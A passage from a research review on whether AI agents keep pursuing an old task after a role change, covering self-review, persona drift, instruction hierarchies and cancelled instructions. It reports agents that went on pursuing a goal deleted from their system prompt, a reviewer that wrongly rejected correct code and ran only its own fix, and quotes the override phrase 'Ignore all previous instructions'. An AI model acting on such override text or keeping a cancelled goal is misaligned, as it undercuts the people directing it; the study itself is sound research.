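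Khullar and colleagues found little of this extra leniency in their baseline. But they compared average ratings of all patches, whereas Jin and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, and the two studies used very different models and tasks. It is unclear whether larger models accept their own coding errors as readily.

Asking a more specific question helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then had a fresh session report that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the errors the model had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the correct answers. For the clock-change patch, the equivalent question might be how many whole days the code counts from midnight to 11:30 p.m. on the day the clocks go back. A reviewer could miss the error in a general reading and still answer that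 question correctly.

### Using a different model

If the same model repeats its mistakes, a different one may catch them. In a follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same 30 pieces of work. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but none of the three did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude on documents (42.1% against 24.5%) and slightly lower on code (37.2% against 40.7%).

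Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One fresh review by each model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. That difference is significant, but it may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining models. On the 29 items with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

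Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, counting the errors that at least one review found and calculating what share both found. The overlap averaged 60% between Claude's fresh and same-session reviews, and 52% between two of its fresh reviews. Claude's fresh reviews had an average overlap of 46% with GPT-5.4's reviews and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Starting a fresh session therefore did not noticeably change which errors Claude found, though using a different model may have affected which errors were found.

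The follow-up has most of the weaknesses of the earlier study because it reuses the same work, planted errors and Claude reviews. The 56.7% comes from one of the better combinations of runs. GPT-5.4 also worked through a coding agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder the agent was in. None of GPT-5.4's reports mentioned the answer files, but it may still have been able to read them. Both studies are by a single author, and others need to replicate them.

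*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger comparison of writers and reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed both models' programs in separate calls. The reviewers could not run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a revision.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
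|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

These results do not support a general rule that another model should do the review. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failing programs, but when it reviewed Claude's work it broke far more programs than it fixed. The quality of the reviewer relative to the writer seems to matter more than whether they are the same model. Claude may also have checked its drafts more carefully as it wrote them, since it took more than twice as long.

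Xiang and colleagues did not include a review in the original session, so they cannot show whether separate calls helped. The reviewers had to return a program, so some fixes may have come from attempting the problem again rather than from finding a defect. One fix counted as successful, but it only removed formatting that had kept the test program from reading the code.

### Reviewers that reject correct work

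A reviewer can also be unfair by being too harsh, even with no conversation history to influence it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 143 correct programs and 157 faulty ones, none of which it had written earlier in the conversation. It accepted none of the faulty programs, but rejected 26 of the correct ones (18.2%). Measuring only how many defects the agent caught would have missed these wrongful rejections.

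The agent could run code and used commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as given just once. The longer review prompt probably invited a fix, so the agent was not necessarily disobeying. But running its own version could not show whether the original worked.

This agent behaved much like an executor even though it had not recently been one, so the same behaviour after a role change would not by itself be evidence of carry-over.

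## Do assigned personas persist, fade or give way to new ones?

A persona is a character and a manner of speaking, such as a vampire or a tutor who answers only with questions. Models usually move away from an assigned persona gradually over a long conversation, which is called persona drift. When an instruction replaces one persona with another, the new one mostly takes over. At first this makes task-set inertia look doubtful, because if a persona can fade while its instruction is still in force, an old role seems unlikely to survive an instruction that ends it.

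In some persona studies, the persona instruction stays in place throughout. In others, a new instruction replaces it, or the instruction is removed and only the conversation remains.

### Personas that nobody changes

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might ask for replies in French and the other for a joyful tone. To check whether a chatbot still followed its prompt, they went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question, and scored the new reply with a short program, such as one that detects French.

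In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's prompt. That prompt was never in its context, so it can only have picked this up from the way the other chatbot wrote.

When two chatbots talk, it is hard to separate the effect of a long conversation from the influence of the partner, which can be strong. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that in 20-turn debates Claude Haiku 4.5 drew other models towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

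Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by giving seven models the same user messages. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character, for example about a favourite book. In goal-oriented conversations, the user asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and added the same test questions at each point.

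A separate model rated the replies for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. All three ratings fell in both types of conversation, and fell further in the goal-oriented ones, even after the researchers accounted for differences in length. Scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished replies with the persona from replies without it fell by 41%. The models were therefore returning to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. Personas also faded in larger models, but less.

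Models playing a character were at first worse at following general instructions and more willing to answer harmful requests than models with no persona. Both gaps narrowed in the interviews as the personas faded. Fading could be a problem in other cases. For example, a tutor told to teach only through questions might start giving students the answers.

### Measuring distance from the default assistant

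Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside the model instead of in its replies. They asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts. Each character had five system prompts and answered 240 questions under each, which makes 1,200 replies. The researchers kept the replies in which the model had really taken on the character and averaged its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The axis is the difference:

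Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) – (average activations across all the characters)

This gives a direction in the space of possible activations. The position of any later reply is how far its activations lie along that direction, and a high value means the model is close to its default. Pushing activations away from the assistant's end made models more likely to claim to be human or to speak in a mystical style.

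Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users and no system prompt for the model under test. The models drifted only slightly from the default in coding and writing conversations, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seen models drift towards the default instead, so models do not always drift in the same direction over a long conversation.

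The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the newest message rather than on its previous position. If that also holds for roles, a clear instruction to review should take effect immediately. But Lu and colleagues did not test the previous position as a predictor, and a user's messages within one conversation tend to resemble each other, so some persistence could have gone undetected.

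### Real coding sessions

A fifteen-turn conversation with a simulated user is short compared with a coding agent's typical session. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied the context at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, so the question could not affect the original session. They began each question by asking the model to set the coding task aside. For comparison, they used a context of the same length and structure made of meaningless text.

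A model asked for its favourite programming language after filler might reply that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it might choose Python. A judge model scored such answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the default assistant's cautious manner. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.2 points lower and GPT-6 was nearly unaffected.

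The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of 0.165 points, but scores from five judges from different companies differed even in whether they rose or fell. The five judges' scores did consistently show more drift in some models, such as GPT-5.5, than in others. Counts of hedging phrases and stated preferences, which need no judge, also changed in the long session.

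These models had no assigned character, so they were drifting from their trained default. They changed mostly in manner and still answered much as usual when asked directly what they were, which makes the result easier to reconcile with the slight drift that Lu and colleagues found in coding. Ding and colleagues also could not reproduce the change in a model's answers by steering its activations along one axis, so the two measures may not capture the same thing.

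The change of manner persisted after a request to set the coding aside, so it is a form of carry-over. It is not a good candidate for task-set inertia, because text from an unrelated session, or from real sessions with their order shuffled, had a similar effect. It was also present at the first point tested and did not grow afterwards. Compaction made almost no difference across 169 cases.

After the long session, the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four older Claude models often broke this rule, though they had followed it after filler. This resembles the reviewer that keeps its old output format. Several models from other companies followed the rule but wrote far more than before. Newer models mostly had little trouble with strict formats.

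### Switching to the opposite personality

Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, tested what happens when a new persona replaces an old one. They prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, with one extreme of a personality trait, such as high openness to experience. After one round of conversation, they added a prompt for the opposite extreme. The model then filled in two standard personality questionnaires. One of them, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items and scores each trait from 1 to 5. The table compares some of its scores with those from a conversation with only the new personality.

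| New personality | Default, no personality | New personality only | After the opposite personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| High extraversion | 3.38 | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| Low agreeableness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| High neuroticism | 2.88 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Low extraversion | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.56 | 4.89 |

The new personality took effect every time, but often more weakly than when it was assigned on its own. After a switch from high openness, which scored 4.60 on its own, the score was 2.30, a little over a third of the way back from the new personality to the old. But low extraversion showed no trace of the old personality, and high conscientiousness was stronger after a switch than without one.

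Jia and colleagues attribute the weakening to a residue of the old personality. Their scores fit a return to the default equally well, because in them the default always lies between the two extremes. Another of their tests, a set of questions about misleading images, supports a return to the default. The model scored 14.1 with high extraversion, 23.9 with low extraversion and 40.6 with no personality. After a switch from low to high it scored 29.9, which is higher than either personality's score, so a blend of the two cannot explain it. A control in which the model talked for one round with no personality before receiving the new one would help to decide between the two explanations.

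The first prompt also stayed in the context, so the model had two contradictory descriptions to follow. It may have compromised between them without any old state persisting. A single round is also hardly enough for habits to form. An agent that changes role after twenty turns has a much longer record of the old behaviour, and it is usually told explicitly that the old job is over.

### When the instruction disappears

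*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an accident that made it possible to study a persona without the instruction that assigned it. The agent, called Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the messaging service Discord. A program also sent it scheduled messages, called heartbeats, to make it check for work. After several heartbeats, the user said hello. The agent replied that it could not send messages on Discord, and referred to Paul as someone else.

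The agent lost its persona because of a fault in the program. Whenever the program resumed a session, it kept the conversation but left Paul's description out of the system prompt. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had worn the persona away, but the agent kept it in all 46 tests with the description still in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

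In the main experiment, which reproduced the fault, none of 20 sessions failed when the description was in the system prompt at every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was there only for the first turn. A session failed if the agent answered the user with a heartbeat code, did not recognise that the user was writing to it, or treated Paul as another person. Failures were as common after one heartbeat as after fifteen.

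The agent could keep its persona without the instruction, depending on what came before. It never treated Paul as someone else in the 20 sessions where it had just spoken as Paul in a conversation with a person, but it treated him as someone else in 8 of the 10 where it had just handled a single heartbeat. Putting the description back restored the persona in all 10 sessions tested. The conversations and heartbeats differed in both content and sender, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

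Some agents seemed to recover when the user contradicted them, but the recovery was often superficial. Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. Most of the others answered that they were Claude, although they could hold a normal conversation and had Paul's history in their context.

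These results come from one model and one program, and the agent still had another identity to adopt because the remaining system prompt was that of Claude Code, a coding tool. The results are still relevant to the goal reversal test, in which two of the models kept pursuing a goal after researchers had deleted it from the system prompt. In both experiments, the history could preserve an instruction's effect after the instruction was removed, but it did not do so reliably.

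### Do reminders prevent drift?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms after every fourth turn, for a total score between 0 and 54.

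Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers varied the content and timing of the reminders. The model received them either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far from its starting point.

| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
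| Two sentences pointing to the persona | When the score drifted | 10.6 | 27% |
| The whole persona again | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| The whole persona again | When the score drifted | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions about particular behaviours | When the score drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no overall advantage over giving reminders on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. The most effective ones came from another model, which compared the student's recent symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote a few sentences about what to correct. That model used ratings of the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so part of the 87% may come from targeting the measure itself. The researchers also did not test these instructions on a fixed schedule.

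Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. With the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady over stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one. The five-point figure includes the drop at the start of the conversation, before any reminders. A single reminder therefore seems to work only briefly, and Leins and colleagues found no type of reminder that stopped the drift.

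Ding and colleagues had more success inserting a short exchange once, after the coding session. It returned nearly all the models to the default assistant's manner. But the exchange told them they were AI assistants with no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions asked about preferences. It also included an example of a correctly formatted command. On other strict formats, it helped no more than a similarly structured exchange that did not mention the persona, so much of its effect may come from interrupting the old conversation.

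The most effective reminder, adapted for an agent that has become a reviewer, would name the agent's mistake. "Your last message proposed an edit; describe the defect instead" should work better than "remember that you are the reviewer", though nobody has tested this on a role change.

### Why an old role might outlast a persona

An executor's role usually has more support in the conversation than a persona does. A persona often rests on one instruction at the start, after which the user asks for recipes and travel plans that require no particular character. An executor also starts with one instruction, but it then repeats the same kind of work in response to every error message and failed test. When the agent is later told to review, it has no similar history of reviewing in its context. An instruction given once may lose influence while behaviour repeated over many turns gains it. The same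 process would then make a persona fade and an old role persist.

Several results fit this account. Llama 2 adopted an instruction it had never received, based only on the other chatbot's messages. Agents kept their characters longer in interviews, where each question prompted the character again, and an agent that had just been speaking as Paul stayed in character after losing his description. Wan and colleagues found that agents in the same situation imitate their earlier actions more when the context is longer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* traced most failures in multi-turn conversations to the model's own previous responses.

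Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, however. A model can also imitate its own early replies in character, which should strengthen the persona, yet the characters faded even in interviews. In coding sessions, the drift appeared early and did not grow.

Training probably accounts for some of the difference. A model playing a vampire is departing from its default behaviour, whereas an agent that fixes code is staying close to it. An executor's habits might persist after a role change because the context contains many examples of them, or because the model tends to fix things anyway. Reversing the order of the roles would help separate these explanations. An agent that has reviewed code for twenty turns should be slow to start editing when asked if repetition matters, but should start at once if the default explains everything.

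How recent the new instruction is also matters. The newest message best predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis, and a request to review is the newest message only at first. As the reviewer opens files and runs tests, the request moves further back and the context again fills with the kind of output an executor works from. A reviewer might therefore review properly at first and start editing later.

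### A character and a job

A role is a job with a goal and limits on what the agent may do, while a persona need not have either, and models can combine the two freely. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. It introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience, only when they pushed its activations away from the assistant persona. Models normally take on professional roles without giving up their identity as an assistant.

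The Assistant Axis is a poor tool for detecting a role change. The characters closest to the assistant's end included "engineer" in one model and "reviewer" in the other two. An agent could therefore switch from writing a patch to reviewing it and hardly move along the axis, whether or not it had dropped its old goal.

A model can also keep a character's manner without the commitments that go with it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested personas from past eras who believed some claims now known to be false. When challenged, the models often withdrew such a claim but kept speaking in character. Models trained on examples of the persona defended only 14% of these claims. A deeper form of character training raised this to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for Qwen 3 8B. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed scenes from stories with and without a character's persona. The persona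 determined who the character was, but the underlying model determined how far the character would go when a choice had consequences, and tended to be cautious.

An agent switched from executor to reviewer might write like a stern reviewer while still judging the patch by whether the tests pass. It might also review well but keep writing the executor's chatty progress notes. Persona studies are a reasonable guide to whether an agent's tone and format will change with its role. They are a much weaker guide to whether it will stop pursuing its old goal, because none of the characters in them had an unfinished job to return to.

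## Which instruction wins when a role changes mid-conversation?

Which instruction wins depends on who gave the old one. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source, but a user cannot overrule the developer. An agent that keeps fixing a bug after a user has asked for a review may therefore be obeying a higher-ranking instruction rather than showing inertia. There is less evidence on how models respond when users cancel their own earlier instructions. In one test, two strong models always complied with the cancellation, while a small one kept following a cancelled instruction up to 40% of the time.

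### How a role change reaches the model

A developer can replace the system prompt, as researchers did in the goal reversal test. This removes the old instruction but not the record of the agent's work. A developer can also add a new system message partway through, which leaves the old instruction in place. A user can ask for a review, or a program can hand the conversation to another agent that has its own instructions and may run on the same model.

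The software determines what a handoff passes on. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation by default, but developers can filter it, for example by removing tool calls. Another setting summarizes the earlier conversation in an assistant message for the new agent. According to the release note *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, version 0.6.0 turned this setting on by default and version 0.7.0 turned it off again. The same program could therefore give a reviewer the full history or a summary, depending on the installed version.

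A handoff with the full history is almost the same as a role change within one agent, because the reviewer receives the executor's turns as assistant messages, as if it had written them. If both agents run on the same model, Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer would be about as lenient towards the patch as the executor would be.

Developers can also keep the conversation with one agent and send only a sub-task to another. Docker's documentation distinguishes a handoff, after which the new agent talks to the user directly, from a tool that delegates a sub-task and collects the result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling a specialist as a tool when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. A reviewer called this way usually gets only the request that the main agent writes, without most of the history. That request could still pass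 on the old goal if it is worded as "confirm that the patch works".

### Ranking instructions by their source

The instruction hierarchy began as a security measure. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Without privilege levels, text on a web page could command an agent as effectively as its owner could. They proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three privilege levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this kind of training to five levels.

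OpenAI currently ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. Only OpenAI can write system messages, so what most developers call a system prompt counts as a developer message. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users.

The *Model Spec* has a separate rule for when the same person changes their mind, which ranking instructions by source does not settle. An instruction no longer applies if a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant", for example by changing the context of the request. Under this rule, a user who asked for a fix and now asks only for a review has replaced the first instruction. But when it is hard to tell whether a user is changing the subject, the model should "err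 on the side of assuming that the earlier context is still relevant". An agent that keeps an old aim after a vague role change may be following this default. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list this rule among the changes.

Assistant messages have no authority under the *Model Spec*. If an executor wrote "next I'll check the autumn case and fix it", that plan gives a later reviewer no reason to edit anything. A handoff summary in an assistant message has no authority either. On a strict reading, the summary only reports the user's original request to fix the bug, and the new agent should follow only its own instructions. The *Model Spec* also forbids models from pursuing any goal that the applicable instructions don't entail, so an agent with task-set inertia would break OpenAI's rules.

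### "Fix the bug" against "only review"

Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to fix the clock-change bug, and twenty turns later the user writes "Only review the patch." The agent then finds the autumn error.

An agent that ranks instructions by message type follows the developer's instruction and repairs the error, while one that follows the latest message reports the error and leaves the files alone. The agent could also try to satisfy both instructions by reading the system prompt as what the company eventually wants and the user's message as a limit on what to do now. It would then report the error and offer to fix it.

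The *Model Spec* does not discuss this case, but it seems to favour the reading that satisfies both instructions. It asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and a developer who deploys a bug-fixing agent presumably doesn't mind a user wanting to see the defects first. It also tells models to stay within the scope agreed with the user, and to ask before taking consequential actions when an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants.

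Intent can also favor the earlier instruction. In one of the document's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that must not give away solutions. A student writes, "Ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem for me step by step." The correct response is to keep tutoring, because the developer wrote the instruction to handle requests like this one.

The table applies OpenAI's rules to several versions of the role change.

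| Who said "fix the bug" | Who later said "only review" | Is the old instruction still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user | No |
| The developer | The developer | No |
| The user | The developer | No, because the developer outranks the user |
| The developer | The user | Yes, as far as the two conflict |
| The user | A file that the agent reads | Yes, because tool results have no authority |

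Behaviour can count as inertia only if it persists after the instruction behind it has been validly replaced. If the developer's instruction is still in force, an agent that edits files against the user's wishes may have misjudged the developer's intent, but this is not inertia, because the task has not ended.

Training models to respect the instruction hierarchy could make this confusion worse. OpenAI reports that training on tasks that require this makes models follow safety rules in system prompts more closely and resist malicious instructions in tool results. The same training might also make a model more likely to keep fixing the bug when the system prompt assigned that task. An experimenter who put the executor's task in the system prompt and the role change in a user message could then mistake obedience to the system prompt for inertia.

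### Do models follow the ranking?

Models from 2024 followed it poorly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including certain keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than twice

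The system message contained one requirement, and the user's message contained the task and the opposite requirement. The researchers tested each pair both ways round and used a program to check which requirement the reply met. The table gives the results for the simplest prompts. For the last column, they numbered the two requirements and added a sentence to the system message saying which took priority.

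| Model | Met a requirement given alone | Met only the system message's requirement | The same, with numbering and a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% |

Longer prompts and other ways of dividing the task between the messages did not change the results much. Averaged over these variations, the models met only the system message's requirement between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time. Numbering the requirements accounted for much of the improvement in the last column. Without numbering, the sentence about priority lowered GPT-4o's score to 36.6%.

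The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of its replies. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12% of replies. In those replies it almost never followed the user, but about half the time it met neither requirement. The content of the requirements also affected which one the models followed. When both requirements were in the user's message, all six models tended to choose lower case over capitals, at least ten sentences over fewer than five, and avoiding the keywords over including them.

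In every test, the system message came first and the user's message last. A model that always followed the latest instruction would do badly on these tests but handle most role changes well. The models had also done no earlier work under either instruction, so the low scores are not evidence of inertia. *Inherited Goal Drift*, which included earlier work, found that a model's adherence to the system prompt poorly predicted whether it would drop an old goal.

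### What earlier replies do to an instruction

In a long conversation, whether a model follows an instruction depends heavily on whether its earlier replies did. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave four open models conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns with an instruction such as "Respond using bullet points." They prefilled the earlier replies so that all followed the instruction, all broke it, or all were unchanged from the source material.

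Compliance was highest when the earlier replies had followed the instruction and fell sharply when they had broken it. Whether the earlier replies had complied mattered more than whether the instruction appeared once, in every user message or not at all. The two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, complied just as well without seeing the instruction when the earlier replies had followed it.

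These results are discouraging for an agent that changes role, because all its earlier edits conflict with the new instruction not to edit. But the models are old, the researchers used no system prompts, and the instruction never changed. A request to review also comes after the contrary behaviour, not before it as the instruction did in these experiments.

A second experiment suggests that repeating an instruction can work better than correcting an earlier reply that broke it. The researchers inserted one such reply five turns before the test. Gemma 2 27B then followed the instruction 74% of the time in 10-turn conversations but only 32% in 50-turn ones. Rewriting the faulty reply raised the 50-turn figure to 40%, while repeating the instruction raised it to 76%. Replacing the conversation with a summary, followed by the instruction, raised it to 79%. For Gemma 7B, rewriting and repeating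 helped about equally, and neither helped much.

Models may also stop following a new instruction sooner than they did the original. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. Resetting the requirements midway restored the models' initial accuracy, but accuracy then declined faster than before. This makes it more plausible that a reviewer would follow the new role at first and begin editing later. However, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models kept to their instructions throughout a very long conversation full of irrelevant text, though the paper says that results might differ if the topic changed more.

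Some developers try to keep models from forgetting standing instructions by storing them separately and supplying them again at every turn. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes such a method, using an example in which the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. The model stops complying by the fourth turn with or without the method, but by the tenth turn it complies again if the method is used. After a role change, such a method would keep supplying the old role instruction along with the new one unless it also deleted the old one.

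### Instructions that users have cancelled

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) reports the test closest to a valid replacement. In each conversation, a user set a programming task and asked for several extra functions, then withdrew the request for one. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of its programs when the user had asked for two extra functions, and in 40.3% when the user had asked for eight. Sometimes a comment above the function said it had been removed. The stronger models Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code never included it.

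Zhu calls this "revocation inertia", but an old task set probably did not cause it. The conversations contained only the user's messages, and the model wrote a single program at the end, so it had not acted on the request before the user withdrew it. With seven similar requests still in force, the model probably lost track of which one the user had withdrawn. The failures also appeared as soon as the user withdrew the request and did not become more common over later turns.

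Training models to remember instructions can make this problem worse. *StateWise* (2026) found that training on requirements given in a single message made models better at keeping to instructions that still applied, but also more likely to return to cancelled ones. Its method instead trains models on conversations in which users change and withdraw requirements.

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, argues that a cancelled instruction is different from a low-priority one. A low-priority instruction still applies when nothing competes with it, whereas a cancelled one should have no effect at all. After an exception made "just this once", the original instruction comes back into force. In the bug-fix example, an agent could reasonably take "Now review the patch" as a pause in the fixing rather than an end to it, deliver its review, and then go back to editing.

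Yang simulated 30-turn conversations, recorded which instructions were in force at each turn, and trained Qwen3 models to begin their reasoning by identifying those instructions. Average scores on five public benchmarks rose by 6.4 points for the 4B model, 10.3 for the 8B and 12.7 for the 32B. These gains are weak evidence that the models drop cancelled instructions because, as Yang points out, almost all existing tests either let instructions pile up or fix the conflicts in advance.

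It can also be hard to tell whether a model is still following a cancelled instruction. If a user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word reply fits both limits. Yang therefore does not count a reply as a failure if it fully satisfies both the old and new instructions. A review that reports passing tests is similarly ambiguous, since both an executor and a reviewer would have reason to mention them.

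Some traces of an old task are fairly harmless. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) measures cases in which a model makes the requested revision but still describes the version it replaced. Similarly, a model that switches from editing to reviewing might open its review by describing what it had changed, but still list every defect correctly. The old task would then affect the wording of the review but not its judgement.

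### Wording that cancels the old role

To end the executor's role validly, the message has to come from whoever assigned it or from someone with more authority. For the clock-change patch, it could read:

> The instruction to fix the bug no longer applies, and it will not resume after the review. Your only task now is to review the patch. You may read files and run tests, but do not change any file. Check whether the patch resolves the customer's complaint about clock changes, as well as whether the tests pass. Return a numbered list of defects.

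The second sentence makes clear that the review is not a pause in the executor's job. Zhu found that a one-sentence note saying that a requirement had been cancelled reduced relapses, and that the effect was not explained by adding a placebo sentence. But the note reduced relapses only about a third as much as rewriting all the requirements still in force as a single specification. That is a good reason to describe the reviewer's job in full as well as saying that the executor's job is over.

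If the developer's system prompt still says to fix the bug, a user cannot cancel that instruction by rewording the request. The developer has to remove it or add a message saying that the review takes priority. Repeating that message would also make sense in a long review, although Leins and colleagues found that reminders only slowed persona drift.

Naming the forbidden behaviour in a reminder carries a small risk. Robinette and colleagues tried a reminder that explained the model's lapse, gave a corrected reply and repeated the instruction. In 50-turn conversations, this lowered Gemma 7B's compliance with security and alignment instructions from 67% to 53%. Many of these instructions banned particular words, and the researchers think that repeating the words taught the model to use them. The larger Gemma 2 27B did not get worse.

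Nobody has tested such a message on an executor that becomes a reviewer. If an agent edited a file right after receiving it, neither a higher-ranking instruction nor a reasonable misreading would explain the edit well. The edit still wouldn't show that an old goal was active, because the agent could be imitating its earlier turns.

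## What inside a model could carry a task forward?

An agent that keeps editing after a valid role change may be copying its earlier turns, carrying an internal state from one turn to the next, or inferring the old task again from its context. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms is correlational. The best causal experiments use very simple tasks and show a model rebuilding its working representation of the task just before each answer. If agents work the same way, an agent continues its old task after a role change because the text in its context still indicates that task, rather than because an internal state has persisted.

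### Copying earlier turns

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, a model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Tokens with larger weights contribute more information. A model has many layers, and each layer has several attention heads that assign their own weights.

Wan and colleagues found a diagonal pattern in these attention weights when agents worked over many turns. While producing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. This pattern, which one would expect from a model filling in a template, appeared even when the replies differed in content. As conversations grew, attention to the model's earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

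In their clearing experiments, Wan and colleagues let the history grow to 12 turns and then cut it back to the latest turn. They also tried keeping only the last six turns, and clearing the history but leaving a summary. The table gives average scores over the eight environments.

| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Periodic clearing | Clearing with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
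| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

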